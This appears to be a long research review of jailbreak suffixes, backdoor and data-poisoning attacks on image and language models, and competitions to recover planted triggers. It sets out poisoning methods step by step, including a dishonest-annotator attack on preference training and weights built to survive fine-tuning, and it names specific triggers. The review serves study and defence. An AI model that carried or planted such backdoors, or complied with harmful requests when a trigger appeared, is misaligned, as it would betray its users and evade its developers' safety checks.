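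A defender can still use what remains. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads these activations and needs no training. Across ten test sets, the version for Llama 3 8B averaged 0.888 out of 1, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, the best of the dedicated safety models they tested. The version for Llama 2 averaged 0.752. Like the defence of Ben-Tov and colleagues, the detector requires access to the model's internals.

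A model can thus represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026) describes other work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some that found many directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of questions too vague to answer. Their directions were clearly different, but strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. A single direction may therefore be enough to predict whether a model refuses, which is how Ball and colleagues used it, but it leaves out much of how the model arrives at a refusal.

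### How far the results extend

The two suffix studies mainly used models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have. The refusal direction also controlled refusal in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and the link between model similarity and transfer held up to 70 billion. But neither result shows that attention dominance or the push determines how universal a suffix is at that size.

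Well-defended models are hard to study in this way because few attacks on them succeed. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack attempts and could use only 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They had too few successes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for more than a preliminary analysis. Ball and colleagues' three measures explained the least variation on Llama 3.2, where suffixes seldom transferred between requests. What is known about why suffixes work therefore comes mostly from models on which they work fairly often.

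The mechanism may also differ for triggers that someone planted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compared two planted triggers with a GCG suffix on 16 examples where all three led to similar replies. The planted triggers' effects on the model's activations were more similar to each other than to the suffix's effect.

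## Planting a trigger by changing the data or the weights

To plant a trigger, an attacker must change the model. Gao and colleagues list six ways to do this: through the training code, a company hired to do the training, pre-trained models offered for download, the training data, training shared among many parties, or the finished model after release. The best-known experiments involve hired trainers, downloaded models and poisoned data.

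### A sticky note on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays another company to train an image classifier and accepts the result if it does well on test images the company has never seen. A dishonest company can copy some training images, add a small mark to the copies and give them wrong labels. The network then learns both the ordinary task and the response to the mark.

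Their first network read handwritten digits, and the mark was one bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Each time, the network gave the attacker's digit for at least 99.9 percent of marked images, and its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The second network recognised American traffic signs. The mark was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a sticky note. The three backdoored networks classified 90 to 94 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. One of them did the same, with 95 percent confidence, for a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow note stuck to it. The toaster patch of the same year had a similar effect on an unaltered network, but a search determined its appearance.

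Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 90.0 percent for a network without a backdoor and between 87.1 and 90.2 percent for the backdoored ones. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76 percent of speed-limit signs, compared with 88 percent for the clean network, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

### Words that keep working after fine-tuning

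Most users of text models download a *pre-trained* model, which has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model can't control this fine-tuning, which may erase the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues looked for weights that would still respond to the trigger after fine-tuning.

Write $L_P$ for the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's label to texts containing the trigger, and $L_{FT}$ for the loss that the user lowers by fine-tuning. A small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss by about

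$$-\eta\,(\nabla L_P)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{FT}$$

Suppose the attacker's gradient is (2, 1) and the user's is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a fine-tuning step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the attacker's loss by about 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. If the user's gradient were (1, −1), the same step would lower the attacker's loss by about 0.1 and strengthen the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues penalised negative dot products while poisoning the model, which favours weights whose backdoor survives fine-tuning. The attacker has to guess the user's loss, but a public dataset for a similar task can be a good enough substitute for the user's data.

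They also replaced each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of words that suggest the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews. The triggers were rare letter combinations that a user's data would seldom contain, so fine-tuning would barely change their embeddings.

The table shows how often the triggers made a fine-tuned BERT model label negative reviews as positive, toxic posts as harmless, or spam as ordinary email. All figures are percentages.

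| Task | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned, attacker has the user's data | Poisoned, attacker has similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic posts | 7.3 | 100 | 96.7–100 |
| Spam | 0.4 | 57.8 | 60.5 |

On film reviews without a trigger, the poisoned model was 92.3 percent accurate and the unpoisoned one 92.9 percent. Spam filters were harder to attack, and Kurita and colleagues suspect this is because spam contains strong signals of its own, like repeated talk of getting rich quickly. When the attacker had only similar data, the spam filter's score on ordinary email also fell from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, which a user would notice.

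Simply training on poisoned texts, without accounting for fine-tuning, also flipped every negative review in three of the four film-review tests. In the fourth, it flipped only 14.5 percent and cut accuracy on ordinary reviews to 83.1 percent. The more careful method therefore mainly makes the attack more reliable.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Some attackers control neither the training nor the weights, but they can publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of such an attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain share, which would make large models safer because they train on more text.

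The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The larger models trained on far more ordinary text, up to 260 billion tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. The trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 means noticeably damaged text. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed.

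The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest model. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent of the training data, a share used in earlier work, attacking the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

It is not obvious why the extra ordinary text doesn't dilute the poison. A plausible explanation is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset some dilution.

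The same pattern appeared when the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

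These behaviours are simple, and the largest models today have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may not apply to every backdoor. One early result is consistent with that lower limit. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the Apertus models, whose developers had put 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, into the training data to make the models reply in German. The trigger did not work reliably, and the researchers suggest there were too few examples.

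### Both routes on the same model

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the models and tasks differ. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried both routes on one pre-trained model, RoBERTa-large. This model had learned by filling in missing words, so a user can turn it into a classifier by giving it a blank to fill. For a film review, the user might add "It was a ___ movie" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad". The researchers fine-tuned such classifiers on 16 or 64 examples per label.

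Neither attacker knew what task the user would choose. The attacker who planted triggers continued RoBERTa's ordinary training while also training it so that each of six rare tokens moved its representation of the blank to a fixed point. Whatever the task, the fine-tuned classifier will assign each of those points to some label. The attacker who searched for triggers did not change the weights, and ran a version of the 2019 search on general text to find strings that made RoBERTa worse at filling in the blank.

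The table shows the percentage of correctly classified texts that each attacker could get misclassified. The found and random triggers were five tokens long.

| Task | Random words | Found triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 | 99.7 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 | 99.8 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 | 99.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1 | 43.7 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews (Stanford) | 33.0 | 62.6 | 99.9 |
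| News topics | 5.6 | 43.9 | 100 |
| Average | 17.7 | 49.9 | 99.5 |

An attack counted as a success if any trigger in the set worked, so these figures don't measure a single universal string. They also somewhat favour the planter, who had six triggers to try on each text while the finder had three. But the planted triggers' success rate varied little with the wording around the blank, while the found triggers' success rate on news topics had a standard deviation of 38 points across four wordings.

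Many of the found triggers consisted of button labels and scraps of web-page code. Xu and colleagues think developers had not properly cleaned the web pages in the training data, so the model learned false associations with this leftover text, which then acted as weak, unintended triggers.

### The two routes, property by property

The planter can choose ordinary names as triggers. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies. Inserting one of them made the poisoned model label every negative review as positive, yet the model was still 92 percent accurate on unaltered reviews. On RoBERTa, by contrast, the finder was limited to button labels. The planter also has more choice of behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a perturbation can make an unaltered image classifier perform a different task only if it covers almost 90 percent of the image.

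Planted triggers usually succeed more often than triggers found against frozen weights, as they did on RoBERTa. The gap can be small when a model has already learned strong links between words and labels from its training data, as in the 2019 entailment attack. A planted trigger still has to outweigh the rest of the text, and the success rate on spam was only 58 percent.

Someone who plants a trigger, unlike someone who searches for one against frozen weights, has to work to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Crude poisoning made the spam filter accept 97 percent of marked spam, but its score on ordinary email fell to 41.0. The planted trigger should also be specific, so that the model ignores strings that merely resemble it. Souly and colleagues tested their German-switching and fine-tuning backdoors with such strings, and the models mostly behaved normally.

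### Survival of further training

Later training can weaken a planted trigger without removing it. When the user fine-tuned Kurita and colleagues' poisoned model in larger steps, the trigger's success rate on film reviews fell from 100 to 65 percent, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points.

Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9 percent of unmarked signs and 61.6 percent of marked ones, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 percent for a clean network retrained in the same way. The mark could still cause errors, but the attack was much weaker than before retraining. The 25 percent drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract came after the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the mark, which also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs to 68.3 percent.

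The evidence for chat models conflicts. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their German-switching trigger, but did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. Preference optimisation on clean data then deactivated it.

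*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the opposite for backdoors planted during pre-training. The backdoors survived clean supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and their success rose with model size. This held for only one of two ways of designing the poisoned documents; the other produced a much weaker backdoor. The two studies planted their backdoors at different stages, which may explain the disagreement, but neither isolates the effect of the stage. The pre-training attack also poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, hundreds of times the share that Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model, so its results don't show that a backdoor made with 250 documents would survive the same training.

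How well a found trigger works depends heavily on how the user adapts the model. The triggers that Xu and colleagues found grew weaker as the user supplied more training examples, while the ones they planted still worked with 128 examples per label. Under conventional fine-tuning, which adds a new output layer instead of having the model fill in a blank, triggers found on the pre-trained model succeeded on 9 percent of texts, compared with 7 percent for random words. However, an attacker who can read the fine-tuned weights can search for a new trigger, while one who relies on planting would need another chance to tamper with the model.

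### Transfer and traces

Triggers found on one model can also work on separately trained models. Xu and colleagues found five-token triggers on RoBERTa that succeeded 50 percent of the time there and 41 percent of the time on classifiers built from BERT-large. Three-token triggers did about as well on BERT as on RoBERTa. Random words might achieve some of this success too, as they did on RoBERTa.

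There is no reason to expect a planted trigger to work on a model that nobody poisoned. An unpoisoned BERT classified only 4.2 percent of negative reviews as positive when they contained Kurita and colleagues' rare words, and ordinary mistakes could explain that rate. A planted trigger may reach other models if someone fine-tunes the altered weights or trains a model on the same poisoned documents.

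Planting a trigger can leave traces that are hard to find. In the largest training run by Souly and colleagues, an inspector would have to find 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack puts no poisoned examples in the stored data, because tampered code creates them during training. They propose comparing the steps of the computation with a trusted record throughout training, which would expose the computation the attack adds.

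Kurita and colleagues checked the weights for planted triggers by measuring how often each word in the vocabulary flips a label. In the film-review and toxicity models, the planted words stood out because they were rare but had very high flip rates. They were less distinct in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. Testing one word at a time could also miss a trigger made of several words.

Filtering the input worked better against found triggers than against planted ones. Xu and colleagues removed every word whose deletion lowered the text's perplexity. On the Stanford reviews, this cut the success rate of found triggers from 63 to 14 percent, but only cut that of planted triggers from 100 to 80 percent. This is surprising because such filters usually catch planted rare words easily. One likely reason is that a five-token trigger may stop working if the filter removes part of it, whereas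 an attacker who has planted six single-token triggers needs only one to get through.

### What a planted trigger does inside a model

In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the mark was present, and the mark did not affect the other neurons. Work on language models suggests that a backdoor there is only partly a separate mechanism, because the trigger has its own detector but the resulting behaviour relies largely on components the model already uses.

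The developers of Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models, planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They used the same technique on texts without triggers to find the heads that carry information about a text's language.

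They then compared the ten most important heads in each case using the *Jaccard index*, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six shared heads). Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while two random lists would average less than 0.01.

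Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Disabling them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had trained on so much French that it was a default language. The causal evidence for reuse is therefore stronger for German than for French.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model:

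1. In the early layers, many attention heads each make a small contribution to collecting information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt.
2. In the middle layers, the signal stays at that token in a form that doesn't look like French. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the model's activations label it as English.
3. In the last layer, the part that processes each token separately turns the signal into higher probabilities for French words. This part accounts for about 63 percent of the trigger's effect and handles ordinary French in the same way.

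A defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss the trigger. Corrupting the activations at the last token in any layer stops the switch, but it can also make the output incoherent, because ordinary text depends on the same activations. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the hidden signal is perpendicular to the direction that represents French. This proposal is less certain than the rest of their account, because they could not identify a stable direction for French in most of the middle layers.

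The model also responds to versions of the trigger that its developers did not plant. It switched to French 98.9 percent of the time with the three words in their original order, at least 96 percent of the time with four of the other five orders, and 70 percent of the time with the fifth, a complete reversal. Shuffling the nine tokens that make up the words mostly destroyed the effect. The early layers apparently detect each word separately and then combine the results in a way that depends little on word order.

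Recognising a trigger and controlling its effect involve different parts of the model. Antoun and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In one middle layer, some features in the attention output identified prompts with the French trigger perfectly, but removing them did not stop the switch to French. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had much more influence on the switch. Removing a selected set of them cut the rate of French from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one of them to prompts without the trigger made the model continue in French 89 percent of the time. With German, removing features could stop the switch completely, but adding the corresponding features almost never caused one.

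These studies all concern one model family and a harmless behavior, switching languages, that the models were already capable of. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers also has to overcome a refusal. GCG suffixes do this by suppressing the model's existing refusal direction. A planted trigger might use the same direction, but Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components or need their own.

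## Two competitions that looked for planted triggers and often found others

Researchers who plant a trigger can check whether someone else's search recovers it. Two competitions ran this test: the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and a contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning. In both, the best teams reproduced the planted behaviour, but often with strings that nobody had planted.

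### A thousand planted pairs in one model

The organisers of the 2023 challenge fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, on 1,000 pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 malicious target strings. When the whole prompt was a trigger, the model continued with the paired target, which it would not normally write there. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), a sentence about investing part of one's income leads to a command that alters a computer's system files.

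Each of these triggers is used without any user text and has to produce one exact string, so they are not universal. They are closer to the ten-token prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied than to the triggers of 2019. But the competition shows how hard it is to tell from a model's behaviour which string someone planted, and the same difficulty arises with universal triggers.

The teams knew all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, which left 800 triggers to find. They also had the weights of both the poisoned model and the original. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the competition's official page, from July they could practise on another poisoned model, but they had only the first week of November to work on the final one.

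Two scores decided the ranking. Both use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the words and short runs of words in two texts and ranges from 0 to 1. If $P_i$ is the set of planted triggers for target $i$ and $S_i$ is the set of triggers a team submitted for it, the likeness score for that target, which the organisers called recall, is

$$\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{u\in P_i}\ \max_{s\in S_i}\ \text{BLEU}(s,u)$$

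and the final score is the average over all the targets. For each planted trigger $u$, the formula takes the most similar string among the team's submissions. The success score, called REASR for "reverse-engineered attack success rate", is the average BLEU between the target and what the model writes when given a submitted trigger.

Recall here is the average, across the planted triggers, of the score for the closest submission to each. If those scores are 0.3 and 0 for two triggers, recall is 0.15 even though the team found neither. A recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that a team recovered one trigger in six. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, warns that both of the competition's metrics depend on its rules and that this recall is not a detection rate.

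The table gives results for the smaller model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They come from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), except the figure for random sentences, which comes from Maloyan's later work.

| Method | Likeness to planted triggers | Success in producing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | not reported |
| 2019 trigger search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
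| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, a search built for auditing models | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's triggers produced the targets almost every time, but they were hardly more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. The 0.027 difference in score may mean nothing, since Maloyan and colleagues put the score for random sentences anywhere between 0.14 and 0.17. It could also be because many searches started from triggers that the organisers had revealed or that earlier searches had found, so some of the original wording may have remained in the submissions.

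### Why the search leaves the planted trigger

Straznickas and colleagues, who won the contest on the smaller model, started GCG at planted triggers they already knew. On the final model, the search stayed at only about 33 percent of these triggers and moved from the rest to nearby strings that gave the target a higher probability. On the practice model, it stayed at 5.5 percent.

Starting from the planted triggers, fifty steps of this search lowered the loss by about 30 percent on the final model and 70 percent on the practice model. If a planted trigger gives its target a probability of 90 percent, lowering the loss by 30 percent raises that probability to 93 percent. The model writes the target in both cases, so the success score doesn't change, but the search replaces the planted trigger with a string that has a lower loss. Since the search moves away from the planted trigger even when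 it starts there, it is unlikely to end at that trigger when it starts elsewhere.

The team tried several other losses meant to favour the planted triggers, and none worked. Another participant, Suri, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, kept searching after finding triggers that worked and submitted those that made the target most probable. Suri did this because the revealed triggers made their targets very probable. Likeness to the planted triggers rose from about 13 to 16 percent, still within the range for random sentences, and success fell slightly.

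The planting did affect these searches, though. While looking for a trigger for one target, Suri saw the model write other planted targets. An unpoisoned model would not be expected to write commands from the organisers' list during such a search. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search went much faster if it started from the trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. The fine-tuning apparently made the planted targets easy to elicit with many strings, including unintended triggers.

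Even with a success score of 0.987, some of the submitted triggers might not have relied on the poisoning. GCG had already made an unpoisoned model, Vicuna-7B, write exact sentences, so some of the triggers might also have worked on the original Pythia. The teams had its weights and could have checked, but the competition scored the triggers only on the poisoned model.

### Poisoning through human feedback

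The SaTML contest used universal triggers and chat models. Its organisers planted the triggers with a method from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The method attacks *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a kind of preference optimisation in which people compare pairs of replies and a second model learns to imitate their choices. The attack works as follows:

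1. A dishonest annotator writes harmful requests and puts a secret word at the end of each.
2. The annotator receives two replies to each request and marks the more harmful one as better.
3. The developer trains a *reward model* on the choices of all the annotators. It learns to give harmless replies a higher score, except when the request contains the secret word.
4. The developer trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The chat model learns to refuse harmful requests in general but to comply when the word is present.

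Write $r(p,x)$ for the score that the reward model gives to reply $x$ after request $p$, with $x^{+}$ for the harmless reply, $x^{-}$ for the harmful one and $t$ for the secret word. The attacker wants

$$r(p,x^{+})>r(p,x^{-})\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(p;t,\,x^{+})<r(p;t,\,x^{-})$$

The reward model was easy to poison. With 212 comparisons poisoned, 0.5 percent of the total, a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the harmless reply in 43 percent of pairs when the request contained the trigger word, down from 73 percent. Without the word, the share stayed at about 74 percent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

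Poisoning the chat model took about ten times as much data. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. One reason is that the attacker has no direct control over step 4, where the chat model writes its own replies and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer uses the same requests in steps 3 and 4 and doesn't check the labels. They think poisoning 5 percent may be impractical for a real attacker.

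With 3 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded if the developer ran step 4 over the data twice, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5 percent and a single pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model is trained on. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two results are hard to compare, because a model may learn less from the same poisoned request twice than from two different ones.

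The resulting trigger was universal and worked even on requests and topics not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not have this effect. Rando and Tramèr also added the trigger word to requests for a model trained on clean data, and its replies became no more harmful, so the word's effect came from the poisoning rather than an existing weakness in the model.

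### Five chat models to search

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B in this way, each with its own planted string. They poisoned 25 percent of the comparisons, five times the share that had been enough before, to make sure all the backdoors were strong. Two of the strings were "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", and another was a jumble of digits and punctuation.

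For each model, a team had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the replies as harmful as possible when added to any question. The string could not contain instructions of its own, and it could not make the model give the same harmful reply every time. The score was

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D} r\big(q,\ f_j(q;t_j)\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the $j$-th chat model, $t_j$ is the team's string for it, $D$ is a set of 2,300 questions that the organisers kept private, and $r$ is a reward model trained on clean data. Safer replies get a higher reward, so the team with the lowest score won.

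The organisers also measured three baselines on 500 public questions. Summed over the five models, the average reward was 12.6 with no added string, 4.2 with random strings and −36.4 with the planted strings. Random strings therefore lowered the reward about a sixth as much as the planted ones did, which suggests that the models' safe behaviour was somewhat fragile even without the right string.

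Twelve teams entered. The table shows the results on the private questions for the top three teams and the team in fifth place.

| String from | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers (planted) | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
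| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| A_struggling_day | −6.0 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −1.2 | −18.9 |
| No added string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The planted string was easier to replace on some models than on others. On model 5, only near-copies did well. Mitka submitted the planted string without its exclamation mark and scored −7.3, while TML's string began with "Global", ended with "IsReal" and scored −6.7. No other team got below −1.2. On model 1, nobody recovered the planted string, "CalatheaOrnata". Six teams reached about −6 or −7 with strings that had no obvious resemblance to it, but the planted string scored much lower, at −12.0.

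The SaTML score measured only how the model behaved, so another string earned the same score as the planted one if it worked as well. *CLAS 2024*, a later competition at NeurIPS, included trigger recovery for models that write code. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the planted triggers were universal, teams knew the targets, and, as in 2023, they received separate scores for how closely their triggers matched the planted ones and how well those triggers produced the targets.

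### Two answers for the fourth model

On model 4, Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and so got the same score as the organisers, −5.18. TML scored better, at −7.09, with a string that shared no token with it. The competition report credits only TML with beating a planted string, but its leaderboard shows that A_struggling_day also beat this one, scoring −6.02 with another unrelated string.

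TML's method explains how this could happen. The team noticed that without a trigger, model 4 often refused unsafe requests in nearly the same words. They used the gradient to shortlist tokens that made this refusal less probable, then tried random replacements from the shortlist and kept those that lowered the reward. This procedure does not check for signs that a trigger was planted. It resembles the GCG suffix search, except that it discourages a refusal instead of encouraging agreement.

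The planted string also need not be the most harmful one possible. The poisoned training made the model comply when it saw that string, but involved no comparison with other strings. Rando and colleagues conclude from the leaderboard as a whole that planted backdoors are a strong upper bound on undesired behaviour. Model 4 is a clear exception, and twelve entries are too few to establish such a bound for the other models.

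The difference between −7.09 and −5.18 also needs some caution. The questions in the final test were private, but the reward model was public, and TML used it to select its string. That string may partly exploit the reward model's errors, whereas the organisers fixed the planted string in advance. A lower reward means that the reward model rates the replies as less safe, not necessarily that they are more useful to an attacker.

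Still, a defender with only these scores would rank TML's string above the planted one and might take it for the backdoor. Blocking TML's string would leave the planted one, "ILoveAppleJuice", working. So a string may not be the planted one even if it produces the planted behaviour more strongly than other strings do.

### What the sibling models revealed

The two best teams also compared the models with each other, which a search on one frozen model can't do. All five chat models started from the same base model and were trained on largely the same data, but a quarter of each model's comparisons contained a planted string unique to that model. The teams reasoned that training would move the embeddings of a string's tokens much further in the model trained on that string than in the other four.

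Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the base model has both "the" and "Juice" at (1, 1). Ordinary training moves "the" to (2, 1) in all five models, so the distance between any two models' embeddings of "the" is 0. "Juice" is part of the string planted in model 4, where it moves to (4, 5), and it hardly moves in the others. The distance between its embedding in model 4 and in each sibling is about 5. Comparing siblings cancels the changes they all share, whereas comparing model 4 with the base model would also pick up the movement of "the".

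TML compared each model's token embeddings with those of its four siblings, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison, and kept only the tokens on all four lists. This left 480 candidates for model 1 and between 33 and 62 for each of models 2 to 5, out of a vocabulary of 32,001. With 62 candidates, the number of possible five-token strings falls from about $3\times10^{22}$ to fewer than a billion.

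Mitka averaged the four distances instead. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The organisers had helped by announcing that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. To find the right order, Mitka compared how the models represented each arrangement of the tokens.

A search on one model measures how that model responds to strings. Comparing sibling models shows what training changed, so it can distinguish a planted string from one that works for other reasons. TML's string for model 4 is an example of the second kind. It caused more harmful replies than the planted string but contained none of the planted string's tokens.

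This evidence was unusually strong in the contest. Rando and colleagues point out that defenders are unlikely to have several versions of a model that differ mainly in their poison, and the high share of poisoned data probably made the traces larger. The 2023 teams had Pythia's original weights to compare with and still could not recover the triggers. One likely reason is that 1,000 different triggers leave a much more diffuse trace than a single repeated string. The organisers had also trained the model to resist standard searches, and Straznickas and colleagues report that this kept them from working out what had changed inside it.

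### A search on an unpoisoned copy

We can't tell from either competition's scores whether the strings unrelated to the planted triggers depended on the poisoning. For the SaTML models, the natural comparison would be a sixth copy of Llama 2 trained the same way but with honest labels.

One test is to try TML's string for model 4 on the clean copy. If the string still led to harmful replies, it would be an ordinary found trigger, and the planted backdoor would have had little to do with its success. A failure would be harder to interpret, because strings optimised on one model often fail on a similar one, and this one might be fitted to details of model 4.

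Repeating the whole search on the clean copy would be more informative. If it found a string that scored about −7, as on model 4, then this kind of safety training leaves such weaknesses even without poisoning. If the same amount of searching found no string that scored below zero, the poisoning probably made model 4 sensitive to many strings besides the planted one, and TML's string would be a trigger that the poisoning created unintentionally. A result in between would suggest that both the safety training and the poisoning contributed.

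Earlier work gives some reason to expect that the search would have found something. Zou et al. and Meade et al. both found universal suffixes that worked on Meta's own Llama 2 chat model, although success varied greatly between searches. The contest models had different safety training, so those results aren't enough to predict a score. Rando and Tramèr's test on a clean model is also inconclusive, because it used their planted word rather than a string found by searching.

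The four siblings could have served as a rough substitute for a clean model, since none of them had learned to respond to model 4's planted string. But the contest tested each string only on the model it was submitted for. The siblings' refusals may also have been weaker in general than a clean model's, because a quarter of the comparisons in each sibling's training data rewarded harmful replies.

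## Telling a planted trigger from one that was always there

Neither competition tested its strings on a clean model. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, turned that test into a formal condition and found that the triggers in some published backdoor attacks fail it.

### The control-model test

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the clean model, $\theta'$ for those of the suspect model, and $x\oplus t$ for an input with the trigger applied. A planted trigger should satisfy

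$$\Pr_x\big[\hat f_{\theta}(x\oplus t)=\tilde y\big]\le p_0+\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_x\big[\hat f_{\theta'}(x\oplus t)=\tilde y\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of inputs to which the clean model gives the target label $\tilde y$ without any trigger. With ten equally common classes, it is about 10 percent. Wang and Zhao typically set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, so the trigger may raise that share to at most 20 percent. They call a trigger that meets the first condition *weak*; a found trigger does not meet it.

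The success rates in the table below are invented, on the assumption that both models rarely give the target label to other inputs when there is no trigger.

| Clean model | Suspect model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | Something in the suspect model's training made the trigger work |
| 94% | 97% | The trigger would have worked without any tampering |
| 40% | 97% | Training strengthened a weakness that already existed |
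| 94% | 4% | The suspect model resists a trigger that works on the clean one, perhaps because someone trained it to |
| 3% | 4% | The string is not a trigger for either model, but the suspect may still have a backdoor that responds to another string |

The first row is the easiest to misread. As with the SaTML strings, a failure on the clean model may only mean that the string didn't transfer, so the auditor should repeat the whole search on that model.

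The clean control model also has to match the suspect model in everything except the poisoning. If the control had much stronger safety training, for instance, an ordinary found trigger would fail on it and wrongly look planted.

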